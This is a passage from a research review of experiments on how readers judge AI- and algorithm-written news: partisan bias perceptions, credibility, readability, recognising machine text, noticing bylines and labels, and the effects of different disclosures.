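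Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, showed 511 Americans fifteen headlines about Donald Trump, of which five leaned against him, five were neutral and five leaned in his favour. Each participant saw every headline credited to a staff reporter, "an automated journalism algorithm", or both, and rated its slant from −5 (strongly against Trump) to +5 (strongly for him).

The neutral headlines produced the hostile media effect in its classic form. When the byline named the algorithm, Trump's opponents rated them +0.51 and his supporters rated them −0.37, so each group thought that they favoured the other. The distance between the groups, here 0.88, is a simple measure of the effect. Taking the same difference for every type of headline gives this table:

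| Headlines | Byline names algorithm | Byline names both | Byline names journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Trump | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| For Trump | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The numbers for the algorithm are larger than the journalist's in every row, so the table doesn't suggest that a machine byline softens the effect. It isn't good evidence that a machine byline strengthens it either, because Jia and Liu found no statistically reliable difference between the bylines for either kind of slanted headline. However, a program generated many of the headlines, and the researchers didn't correct its grammar, so participants read lines such as "Trump Said That Shouldn't Matter Those State of the Union Ratings". Such a line under a staff reporter's name might make readers doubt the byline.

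The result was slightly more hopeful for full articles. In *Does Polarizing News Become Less Polarizing When Written by an AI?* (2024), Wischnewski and Krämer gave people an article for or against gender-neutral language in German, and analysed the answers of 428 participants after excluding those with no opinion on the subject. When the article carried a journalist's byline, readers who agreed with it rated its credibility 5.28 out of 7 and those who disagreed rated it 3.97, a gap of 1.31. With a machine byline, the ratings were 5.21 and 4.21, a gap of 1.00. The researchers had registered their test of this difference in advance, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

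In an unplanned analysis that took account of how strongly people felt, the more closely an article matched the reader's opinion, the more the machine byline reduced its credibility. Even if this result holds up, it means that people became less attached to their own side's news, not that they became more open to the other side's.

Liu and Wei found that machine bylines reduce emotional involvement, which could plausibly explain any such effect, but the German-language study can't confirm this. Its abstract reports that the machine byline lowered enthusiasm but not anger, while its discussion reports the opposite. Among readers who disagreed with the article, average anger was higher under the machine byline (3.28 against 2.86).

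Jia and Johnson offered 351 Americans stories about gun control and abortion. Participants preferred stories that matched their views and found them more credible, whether the byline named a journalist or an algorithm. However, readers who supported gun rights were more inclined to choose a story that shared their view if it was credited to a journalist.

### Why seeming neutral does not earn more trust

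Participants in the *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* experiment perceived AI journalists as less biased than human journalists but trusted them less. So something else about a machine author can outweigh the benefit of seeming neutral.

Waddell's 2025 data show how much each route contributed. In a mediation analysis, researchers estimate how far a byline shifts some belief (*a*) and how far credibility rises or falls with that belief (*b*). The product is the part of the byline's effect that runs through the belief:

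$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

The algorithm's byline raised agreement with the machine heuristic by an estimated 0.20 points (*a*), and each point of agreement was associated with a 0.10-point increase in credibility (*b*), for a gain of 0.02 points on the seven-point credibility scale. The byline lowered perceived bias by an estimated 0.09 points, and each point of perceived bias was associated with a 0.43-point decrease in credibility, for a gain of about 0.04. Neither gain differed reliably from zero. The byline also had a direct effect, separate from both beliefs, that lowered credibility by 0.27 points. The three effects add up to −0.21, close to the difference between the two groups' average ratings. To cancel the direct loss through perceived bias alone, the byline would have had to lower the bias rating by about 0.6 points instead of 0.09.

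Experimenters assign the byline at random but not readers' beliefs, so a link between a belief and credibility may reflect some third trait, a weakness Jia and Liu acknowledge in their own study. Wischnewski and Krämer found a sign of this. People who thought algorithms objective and accurate rated the news article as more credible whichever byline it carried, though a belief about machines should not improve a journalist's ratings. The researchers suspect that such people are more trusting in general.

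The cause of the direct loss is less clear. *The MAIN Model* contains two rules of thumb that could work against a machine author. One is the authority heuristic, by which people give more credence to an expert or official source. A staff reporter has training and an employer to answer to, and Liu and Wei's participants rated the machine writer as less expert. But when Wischnewski and Krämer told participants that their algorithm followed the usual quality standards, participants judged it about as competent as the journalist, though still less trustworthy.

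Sundar's social presence heuristic concerns the feeling of dealing with a person. Sundar expected the content to determine whether this heuristic or the machine heuristic applies, with machines having the advantage in choosing news objectively and human-like sources in emotional matters. Readers of a political story about abortion or refugees may want it to be free of bias and also want a writer who understands what is at stake, but a machine byline offers only the first.

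Several experiments fit this account. In Waddell's 2025 study, the bylines differed most on "authentic", with the journalist rated about half a point higher. In *The Effects of Anthropomorphism on How People Evaluate Algorithm-Written News*, readers felt more involved in a story, and liked it more, when a human or a "humanized" algorithm had written it than when an ordinary algorithm had, but they rated all three as equally credible.

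Readers' expectations are a rival explanation. According to the University of Florida's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms*, an account of Waddell's work, readers who assume that a machine is free of bias may expect too much of its article and mark it down when it disappoints them. On this view, the machine heuristic causes part of the penalty. Yet Jia and Johnson explain why a machine byline helped interpretive news in Liu and Wei's experiment by saying that readers expected little of a machine and were pleasantly surprised. Because expectations can explain either a gain or a loss after the fact, researchers cannot use them to predict the result unless they measure what readers expect before they read.

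In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers who dislike the other side's media would accept a machine as a neutral alternative. They showed 2,011 Americans pairs of invented Facebook posts from Fox News, CBS News, MSNBC or a fictitious "AI News", and asked half of them which post in each pair was more trustworthy. This group chose posts from their own side's outlets 64 percent of the time, posts from AI News 41 percent and posts from the other side's outlets 40 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

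The researchers had predicted that AI News would beat the opposing outlets, especially on abortion and immigration, where partisan bias is most obvious. It did not, on those topics or overall, even among people who trusted AI in general. The questions covered trust and reading, not bias, so some readers may well have thought AI News neutral, but if they did, that didn't earn it their trust. Tandoc, Lim and Wu, in *Man vs. Machine?*, showed 420 people in Singapore either an objective or a non-objective article. On average, these readers likewise found algorithms, journalists and combinations of the two equally credible as sources.

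### From rule-following software to language models

The belief that machines have no opinions is more accurate for template software than for language models. A template can produce only the sentences people wrote for it, so any slant lies in choices that an editor can inspect, such as the BBC's decision about when an election win counts as "very narrow". A language model learns its wording from text by people who hold opinions, and no one can tell in advance how it will describe a protest or a tax cut. Zoizner and colleagues cite research that found gender and racial biases in such systems and often a left-leaning tendency in their answers. They also cite studies in which people tended to overlook bias from machines. Readers may therefore trust a model to be neutral when it is not.

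The program behind Jia and Liu's headlines shows how easily software can produce politically slanted text. It was a neural network, trained on 364,986 stories from 22 American news organisations, that could rewrite a headline to flip its political slant. One group of headlines about immigration included "Trump Administration Considers Tearing Families Apart in New Immigration Crackdown" and "Trump Offers Dreamers A Path to Citizenship, Tough on Other Immigrants". The researchers tested eight groups of headlines on 90 readers and dropped three because readers did not see the intended slant. Readers did see it in the other five, which suggests that people can recognise partisan wording in a headline whether a newsroom or a program produced it. Subtler slant, such as which facts a long article includes, would be harder to spot.

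Most experiments on the machine heuristic have not asked about language models by name. Waddell collected data for the 2025 study in July 2023, when ChatGPT was already well known, but the machine byline read "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter", after the template-software company. Jia and Liu also credited an algorithm, while Zoizner and colleagues used the label "AI". None of them compared template software with a chatbot on the same article, so their results can't show whether readers think the template is more neutral.

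Sundar's *The MAIN Model* predicts that a machine-like interface will bring the machine heuristic to mind and that a human-like one will weaken it. It treats voice, language and personality as cues that make software seem human, and chatbots have all three. People who talk to a chatbot every day may therefore come to think of AI as having a manner and perhaps a point of view, and may carry that impression over to a news byline that says "AI". Waddell suggests that the belief in neutral machines may already have faded since 2008. The 2025 study measured agreement only once, however, so it can't show whether the belief faded or few readers ever held it.

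## Readability and writing quality

Researchers use "readability" to mean how easily people understand a text, how much they enjoy it, or how good they find its style. An editor needs to know which of these a low score refers to, because a confusing story and a dull one need different changes.

### Clear but dull

Columbia Journalism Review reprints an automated story about Apple's quarterly results. The story compares Apple's revenue forecast with the analysts' forecast, reports how the share price moved since January and over twelve months, and ends with a note naming the software. A reader could understand every sentence and still give the story a low score for readability, which Graefe and colleagues measured by averaging ratings on four adjectives. For example, ratings of 4 out of 5 for "well written", 3 for "interesting", and 1 each for "entertaining" and "vivid" average 2.25, about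 what German readers gave the machine texts in 2014.

An earnings report can hardly score much higher on this scale, and perhaps it shouldn't, because people who look up financial news want the facts quickly. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, warns that sophisticated prose may make those facts harder to understand.

Other questionnaires group the adjectives differently. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2025) built their readability scale from "boring", "enjoyable", "interesting", "lively" and "pleasing", which are all about pleasure, and counted "clear" and "well-written" towards expertise. Clerwall put "clear", "well written" and "not boring" in a single scale. The same opinion of the Apple story would therefore produce a poor readability score on Gilardi's scale and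 a middling one on Clerwall's.

### Why template stories were hard to follow

The best evidence on ease of understanding comes from Britain. In early 2023 Stalph, with Sina Thäsler-Kordonouri and Neil Thurman, had the polling company YouGov show 4,734 online news readers one article each, with no byline. The articles came in twelve sets of three, each made up of a template story from the automated news service RADAR, the same story edited by a journalist, and a journalist's own article. Each set's articles used the same data, took the same angle and covered the same place. The editors had, for example, added quotes from local spokespeople or cut what didn't matter locally. Readers rated the articles on scales from 1 to 60.

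| Average rating | Journalist's article | Edited template story | Template story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding the article | 46.1 | 43.9 | 42.9 |
| Ease of understanding its numbers | 44.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 |
| Liking | 33.7 | 33.4 | 32.8 |

Readers found the template stories harder to understand, by about 0.24 standard deviations for the whole article and 0.31 for the numbers, but they liked all three kinds of story about equally. Based on the German ratings alone, one would expect the reverse, that readers would follow machine text easily but not enjoy it. Editing closed about a third of the gap in understanding, though that gain could be due to chance. The ratings measure how well readers felt they understood the stories, because the researchers didn't test comprehension.

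Thurman's *Too many numbers and worse word choice* is a follow-up analysis of why the gap exists. It compares the edited template stories with the journalists' articles, using data from 3,135 readers. In the earlier paper, 1,593 people read an edited story and 1,542 read a journalist's article, also a total of 3,135, so the two papers almost certainly use the same survey. The follow-up explains the first result but doesn't independently confirm it.

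Readers were less satisfied with the amount of numbers in the automated stories and with their use of percentages, rounded figures and numerical comparisons. They also found some of the words less suitable or accessible, and missed description that would help them picture the subject. The numbers and word choice partly explained why the stories were harder to understand. Readers rated both kinds of article equally on narrative structure and flow, so those did not explain the difference. In the group interviews that supplied the survey questions, some of the 31 participants had called "median" too abstract and "pay packet" archaic, according to Press Gazette.

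These faults probably come from how templates are written. A template writer has to cover every version of the story without knowing which figures will matter, so the safe choice is to print them all. A data table also has no details for describing a scene. Genre plays a part too. In *Number Soup* (2022), a set of case studies of news crowded with statistics, the densest reports were mostly brief updates on the economy or health. But the British articles came in matched sets, so genre can't account for much of the gap there. Thurman recommends using fewer numbers, explaining difficult words and adding description, all of which a template writer could do.

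### What language models changed

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), readers found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more captivating than human-written ones. They also read ChatGPT's texts faster and made no more mistakes on the attention-check questions.

Readability scores can differ from readers' judgments. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) compared the two kinds of text with a readability score and found the language models' explanations more complex and harder to read. The two studies used different texts, so they don't contradict each other, but a publisher shouldn't assume that a model's prose is simple because readers call it clear.

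Gilardi and colleagues investigated whether people avoid AI news because they think it is badly made. In an earlier Swiss survey, 84 percent of respondents said they would read news made without AI, 55 percent would read news made with its help, and 29 percent would read news written entirely by AI. In May 2024, the researchers recruited 599 adults in German-speaking Switzerland and had them judge articles before telling them where the articles came from.

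The researchers started with ten reports on Swiss politics from the website of SRF, the public broadcaster, and made two more versions of each. For the AI-assisted version, they gave ChatGPT the whole report and told it to write 300 words as an SRF journalist without leaving out any information. For the AI-generated version, they gave it only the headline and, if there was one, the introductory paragraph. Each participant read two excerpts of the same kind, cut off at 150 words as if by a paywall, and rated them from 1 to 5. Participants then learned how the texts were made, saw the excerpts again, and said whether they would read on.

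| Average rating | Journalist's article | AI-assisted | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before learning the origin* | | | |
| Credibility | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Expertise | 3.56 | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| Readability | 3.15 | 3.14 | 3.19 |
| *After learning the origin* | | | |
| Willing to continue this article | 2.48 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| Willing to read AI-generated news in future | 2.37 | 2.34 | 2.46 |

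None of the differences in quality is larger than chance would produce. The estimates make it unlikely that the AI-generated articles lost more than about a quarter of a standard deviation in credibility. Any loss on the expertise scale, which includes "clear", was probably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, so the articles show no sign of the deficit that British readers found in template stories.

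The main conclusion rests on the last row. People who had just read AI-generated articles rated them as highly as others rated a journalist's, but were no more willing to read such news in future than people who had read only journalists' work. Willingness was below the middle of the scale in all three groups. If low opinions of the articles caused the reluctance, reading articles they rated well should have reduced it at least a little, although they read only two short excerpts.

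This argument has a gap because the credibility scale consisted of "biased", "fair" and "objective", and didn't cover accuracy. The equal scores mean that readers found ChatGPT's political reports as even-handed as SRF's. In the AI-generated articles, ChatGPT had to supply most of the facts itself. A reader could rate such an excerpt highly and still avoid AI news for fear of errors that a reader can't see, which is a concern about quality. Later researchers have begun to measure accuracy separately from other qualities. In *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), 53 people scored data stories by AI agents and by humans without knowing which was which, and rated how well the claims matched the data separately from the pacing of the narrative.

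The result in the fourth row surprised the researchers, whose registered plan had predicted that people would be less willing to continue an article once they knew about the AI. Instead, their willingness rose by more than half a standard deviation. Gilardi and colleagues suggest curiosity as the reason, which fits the lack of change in the last row, since people can want to see how ChatGPT finishes an article without wanting to get their news from it.

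When readers learn who wrote a text may also matter. In *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship*, people were told the supposed author of the article about wolves before they read it, and the text introducing the algorithm added that checking by a human was "no longer necessary". Their intention to read was slightly lower for the algorithm than for the journalist (3.54 against 3.75). Message credibility was also lower (3.62 against 3.82, a d of about 0.36), so Licenji and Hoxha's summary of the study as showing no difference in credibility doesn't match its averages.

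### Who judges the style

Most of the newer blind comparisons concern literary writing, where the results depend heavily on who the judges are. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by AI. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with odds of nearly eight to one on quality. The general readers chose the AI excerpt in 50 to 62 percent of trials, depending on the model.

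The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about writing quality. Their agreement was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, while the trained readers' was 0.41. News experiments usually recruit general readers. If their tastes in news prose vary as much, an average score for "well written" may be a poor measure of the prose, and a tie between a journalist and a model may result from opposing preferences that cancel out.

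Readers' enjoyment of a text also depends on who they think wrote it. In *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, Mehrotra (2026) describes an experiment in which people often rated AI-written short stories higher until they learned who had written them. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (University of Michigan, 2026) reports that people enjoyed identical creative writing less when they believed the writer had used AI.

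The effect is less uniform for news. Park and Molla gave 301 people articles on finance, weather and sports, with identical wording whether the byline named an AI system or a human journalist. The AI byline lowered credibility consistently across domains, but its effect on readability varied. Park and Molla attribute this variation to readers' expectations of each genre and the stakes of the information. Readers might, for instance, want some excitement from a match report but not from a weather forecast.

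A byline doesn't affect how difficult a text is, so when readers' readability scores differ with the byline, they must reflect something else, such as the reader's mood or willingness to make an effort. Researchers who want to know whether people understand machine-written news would do better to ask them questions about its content.

### Fluent text and belief

Readability matters for trust because people use it as evidence. Good prose used to take education and editing, so a polished article was somewhat more likely to come from someone who had also checked the facts. Bayes' rule shows how much a reader could learn from polish:

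$$\frac{P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{polished})}{P(\text{unreliable} \mid \text{polished})} = \frac{P(\text{reliable})}{P(\text{unreliable})} \times \frac{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{reliable})}{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{unreliable})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of reliable articles and 40 percent of unreliable ones are polished. A reader who began with even odds should then think a polished article twice as likely to be reliable as not. If language models raise the second figure to 80 percent, polish no longer helps the reader judge reliability. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in economic terms in *Beyond "Made with AI"*: a signal is informative only while it is hard to fake.

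Readers who still treat ease of reading as a sign of truth will believe too much, and psychologists have good evidence that people do this. Zhang and colleagues cite research going back to 1977 on how ease of processing affects belief. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, and Reber and Schwarz found in 1999 that they also do so when its colour makes it easy to read. Those experiments used single statements, so the results may not apply to longer texts such as news articles.

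In the 2025 study *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, people revised scientific abstracts and were more confident about those that AI had generated. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readable people found the abstracts. Yet when nobody disclosed the source, reviewers were about as likely to accept abstracts that had started as human text as those that had started as AI text, so there is no sign that the extra confidence went with better work. Similarly, readers in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* rated the ChatGPT texts clearer and more believable, but they did not rate the source as more competent or trustworthy.

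Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers can tell accurate text from invented text when both are well written. They prepared short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing, some accurate and some invented, and matched them for length and tone. One invented text credited the origins of silk to an emperor of the "Hua Dynasty", which never existed. The 81 participants rated how factual each text seemed, from 0 to 10. Without a label or other signal on the page, the invented texts averaged 6.28 and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference easily explained by chance. One participant said the texts "sound believable and well written", and another judged by how a text "was worded and flowed".

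The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from those numbers. The accurate text without a label was always about quantum computing, while the invented texts were about silk and matcha, so some of the result may reflect how believable people find each subject. Only about a third of the participants rated the accurate text without a label. By a rough calculation, readers could favour the accurate text by a little over half a point without the experiment detecting it.

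All the texts were also fluent. The experiment therefore shows that fluent prose didn't give the inventions away, but not how much the fluency contributed to readers' belief. To measure that, researchers would need to test the same false claims in clumsy prose as well. They would also need to choose which readers to include. Zhang and colleagues excluded self-described experts in the subjects, and a historian of China would have doubted the silk text because of the dynasty's name, however well the rest was written.

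## Whether readers recognise machine text and notice labels

Fluent prose does little to help readers tell true statements from invented ones, and most readers can't use it to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A label can change a reader's rating only if the reader notices it. Without a label, readers can mark a text down for being machine-written only if they guess that it is.

### Guessing the author

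Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman ran six experiments with 4,600 participants for *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022). Participants read online self-descriptions and judged whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They did little better than chance, partly because they relied on misleading cues. For example, they took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but the AI texts contained these just as often. The researchers also showed that AI systems could exploit such beliefs to write text that people judged "more human than human".

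Tests with later models have mostly given similar results. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only 2 of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were reliably above chance. But Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, not the number of texts they judged, so a study with two judges could never count as above chance. In one such study, the two judges identified AI-written application statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy. The review is good evidence that the average reader is bad at recognising AI text, but it can't show how many readers are good at it.

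Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate short news texts on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Texts by six language models averaged close to the middle, and human-written texts scored almost the same (d = 0.04). This is weaker evidence than it looks because about 98 percent of the texts were machine-written. That probably leaves fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgements for human writing, too few to rule out a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The paper's figures also conflict, because it reports that every participant judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgements. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024.

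### Readers who can tell

Some people recognise AI text very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), two of whom later worked on the audit of American newspapers, paid nine freelancers to sort non-fiction articles into human and AI writing. Half the articles came from publications such as the Associated Press and the New York Times, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each, of similar length, from the same title and subtitle. Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing, and five used them often. The table shows their results on the 60 articles that all nine judged. GPT-4o wrote half of them.

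| Freelancers | AI articles they caught | Human articles they wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use AI for writing | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Often used AI for writing | 92.7% | 4.0% |

The five frequent users then judged another 240 articles, some by newer models and some that the researchers had disguised by paraphrasing or by prompting the model to sound human. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

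The frequent users looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human reporters repeat "says", while AI also uses "notes" and "explains". The inexperienced freelancers treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, and also a neutral tone, which would lead them to suspect much ordinary news reporting. They expected people to write more grammatically than software, although people make more mistakes. Yet they were nearly as confident as the frequent users, at 4.03 compared with 4.39 on a five-point scale.

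The experiment shows that some readers are skilled at recognising machine text, but it doesn't show how common they are. Russell and colleagues tested five people, found that one was almost perfect, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Skilled readers can also fail when models change. One of the resulting group of five caught at least 87 percent of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17 percent of those by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the o1-pro articles that the researchers had disguised.

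In daily reading, a guess is also worth less than in a test where half the articles are AI-written. Suppose that 9.1 percent of newspaper articles contain AI text, the share that the newspaper audit flagged. The chance that an article flagged by a typical frequent user really is AI-written would then be

$$\frac{0.927 \times 0.091}{0.927 \times 0.091 + 0.040 \times 0.909} \approx 0.70$$

So three in ten of the articles that such a reader suspected would be human-written. For the inexperienced freelancers, the same calculation suggests that about 10 percent of the suspected articles would be machine-written, barely more than the 9.1 percent they could have assumed without reading.

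Published tests of human readers do not yet cover the models of 2026, but automatic detection has kept improving. When Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether AI had written the disguised o1-pro articles, it identified only 7 percent of them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models, given a similarly simple prompt, now identify AI text about as well as specialised detectors such as Pangram, and can often name the company whose model wrote it. A suspicious reader could therefore get a much better answer by pasting an article into a chatbot than by guessing.

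### What readers assume when nobody asks

Readers have to become suspicious before they check whether a machine wrote a text. Detection tests don't measure whether readers would become suspicious on their own, because participants are told to look for AI. Ramos's review includes a small study of text conversations in which participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who did not know.

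One study suggests that most people assume by default that a human wrote the personal messages they receive. The University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, an account by one of the researchers, describes how more than 1,300 American adults read AI-generated messages such as an emailed apology. Participants who knew that AI had written a message called the sender lazy or insincere, while those who believed a person had written the same words called the sender genuine and thoughtful. Another group was told nothing about the author. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that this group credited the sender with as much mental effort as people did when they knew the writer was human.

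News may differ from personal messages, because readers expect an apology to come from the person who sends it but may not expect a person to have written a weather report. If news readers do assume a human author, they will rate an unlabelled AI article as they would a human-written one, however poorly they would do in a detection test.

### Bylines that readers miss

Most experiments on bylines assume that participants read them. Waddell tested this in the 2025 study by showing participants a weather or stock-market story under the byline of either a named reporter or an "algorithm reporter". Half of the participants first saw a notice naming the kind of author, such as "Please note that this news story was written by a human journalist", and had to stay on that page for five seconds. All participants later answered a question about who had written the story.

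With the notice, about 98 percent answered correctly. Without it, no more than 53 percent did, whichever byline they had seen, mostly because people said they could not remember. Some may have read the byline but forgotten it before the question, so 53 percent may understate how many noticed it.

Readers rated the algorithm's story 5.04 out of 7 for credibility and the journalist's 5.24, a gap of 0.2 points. These averages combine people who saw the notice with people who did not. The gap was close to zero among those who did not see it (p = .94), so it must have been about 0.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, among those who did.

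If readers who miss a byline rate the story as though it had none, then

$$\text{average penalty} = \text{share who notice} \times \text{penalty among those who notice}$$

If half of the readers without the notice had seen the byline and reacted as strongly as those with it, the gap in their group would have been about 0.2 points. Waddell had only about 200 readers per byline in that group, too few to reliably tell a gap of 0.2 from none. The result therefore does not show whether readers who spot a byline for themselves care about it. The notice may also have suggested to participants that the author mattered to the researcher, and some may have adjusted their ratings accordingly.

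The kind of credibility the algorithm lost is also unclear. Waddell's credibility score averages ratings of "accurate", "authentic" and "believable". The algorithm's story scored 0.10 points lower on "accurate" and 0.08 lower on "believable", but 0.43 lower on "authentic", which accounts for about 70 percent of the gap. Of the eleven individual ratings, only "authentic" and "trustworthy" differed reliably, and the difference on "trustworthy" (p = .01) would not be significant after the usual correction for running eleven tests.

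### Labels below the text

Readers are just as likely to miss a label that comes after the text. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a ChatGPT answer to a common question about diets, supplements or snacks. For about half of them, a line directly below the answer read "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The answers were under 200 words, so readers did not have to scroll through a long article to reach the line.

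Of the 383 people shown the line naming the text's author, 41.5 percent later said that the text had named one. Only 135 (35 percent) could identify the author as ChatGPT or an AI. Some of the others who remembered a source typed nonsense or said they had forgotten what it was.

The label had no reliable effect on any of the ratings. Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the label and 5.38 without it, a difference that chance would produce about six times in a hundred. If the whole gap came from the 35 percent of readers who could name the author, their trust would have fallen by about half a point. But König and colleagues also analysed these readers separately from the rest and found no reliable difference in trust.

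Readers who had noticed the AI label were less willing to share the information than readers who had missed it, averaging 3.34 against 3.83 out of 7. The label may not be the cause, because the two groups seem to have differed to begin with. Readers who missed the label had in effect read the same thing as people who were shown no label, yet the latter averaged only 3.61. Those who noticed the label had more years of education and knew more about nutrition, and such people may share less health advice whatever its source.

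Participants also wrote a WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had learned. Only 17 of the 569 usable messages mentioned AI. Even if all 17 came from people who had seen the label, that is about 6 percent of that group's messages. The other messages would have given the friend no sign that the advice came from a chatbot.

People also seem to forget quickly that information came from AI. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites. Three sites had AI-written content, as ChatGPT does, and three had human-written content, as Wikipedia does. In a surprise test, participants had to say which site each statement came from. Someone who remembers only that a chatbot supplied a statement will guess among the three AI sites, so the pattern of wrong answers shows whether people remember the kind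 of source. Participants had an estimated zero chance of remembering that a site was AI-written and a 12 percent chance of remembering that it was human-written. Their estimated chance of recognising the statements themselves was 79 percent. They also had almost no memory of the individual sites, so they may forget sources in general rather than AI sources in particular.

### Two kinds of advance notice

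Waddell's penalty appeared only when a notice came before the story, but in a British experiment, advance information about AI reduced a label's effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income. Half of them saw a ChatGPT label at the end, which slightly lowered the article's perceived accuracy. Before the article, a random half of all participants had read that generative AI can produce human-like writing and that news organisations had begun to use it, and had answered a question about how much they had heard of it. The label's effect was 0.16 points smaller in this group, on a five-point scale. Together with the average effect, this implies that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about a quarter of a point among people who had not read the introduction and by less than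 a tenth of a point among those who had.

Waddell's notice told readers who had written the article they were about to read, which made them far more likely to know that it was an algorithm. The British introduction discussed AI in general and did not mention who had written the article. Wang and colleagues had expected it to draw attention to the label and so increase the penalty. They suggest that it instead made AI seem normal, so the label was less of a shock.

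An introduction like this could also shrink the label's effect by making people suspect that AI had written the unlabelled article. The published averages suggest that this explains at most a small part of the result. Reading the introduction raised the accuracy ratings of the labelled article by about 0.11 points and lowered those of the unlabelled one by about 0.05, a drop that chance could easily explain. None of the survey's closing questions were about the label, so nobody knows how many participants saw it. The introduction may have led more people to notice the label and also made those who noticed it mind it less.

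A publisher could show a pop-up before each AI-written story, like Waddell's notice, or explain how its newsroom uses AI, much like the British introduction. No experiment has yet tested these notices separately and together on the same article. Doing so would show whether general information still reduces the penalty when every reader knows who wrote the text.

### Mistaking a real photograph for an AI image

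Readers can also react as if AI had been used when it hadn't. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The picture with it was either the original news agency photograph or a close copy made with OpenAI's DALL·E, and appeared with or without a caption stating its origin. Participants then chose whether to subscribe to the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

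| Picture | Caption | Thought it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | none | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph | agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image | none | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image | AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, yet nearly half of those shown the AI label still answered that the picture was not AI-generated. More than four in ten said the real photograph was AI-generated, even with the photographer's credit below it. They had to answer yes or no, so many may have been guessing, and the question itself could have made them suspicious.

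Adena and colleagues report that neither the picture nor the caption reliably changed how many people wanted the newsletter. However, demand for the newsletter and the outlet's perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the picture was AI-generated, including those who had seen the real photograph.

The paper also reports that an AI image raises demand by about 10 points when people fail to recognise it. This is the same finding in another form, because the comparison is between people who mistook an AI image for a real photograph and people who mistook a real photograph for an AI image, so the two groups also differ in what they believed. Among people with the same belief, demand was about the same whichever picture they had seen.

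Adena and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, and they asked about them after the newsletter choice. Someone who disliked the article or distrusted the site might have turned down the newsletter and then been more likely to call the picture fake. The researchers therefore ran a further analysis using only the differences in belief produced by the randomly assigned AI label. Believing that the picture was AI-generated still lowered the outlet's perceived quality. The estimated effect on newsletter demand was also negative, but too imprecise to rule out no effect, because the label had changed so few people's minds.

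A few participants who did notice the label thought it covered more than it said. One wrote that the words under the picture showed that the whole article was AI-generated.

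## What different disclosures do to trust

When a newsroom labels an article only as "AI-generated," readers can't tell whether nobody checked it or an editor completely rewrote it. Publishers can tell readers five different things, separately or together.

| What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|
| that the newsroom used AI | "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" |
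| how much of the work AI did | "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced" beside the headline |
| which task AI did | transcribing interviews, translating, summarising |
| who checked the result | "All content was reviewed, edited, and approved by a human journalist" |
| which sources the text drew on | links to the reports that the software used |

### The plain label

Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, tested a label on news that software really had written. They recruited 1,483 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each person one of three articles by HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Every article carried the byline "Intelligent Press", an invented news organisation. Some participants also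 saw a label above the first paragraph, adapted from text on HeyWire AI's website. It said that the organisation had used AI to generate the article.

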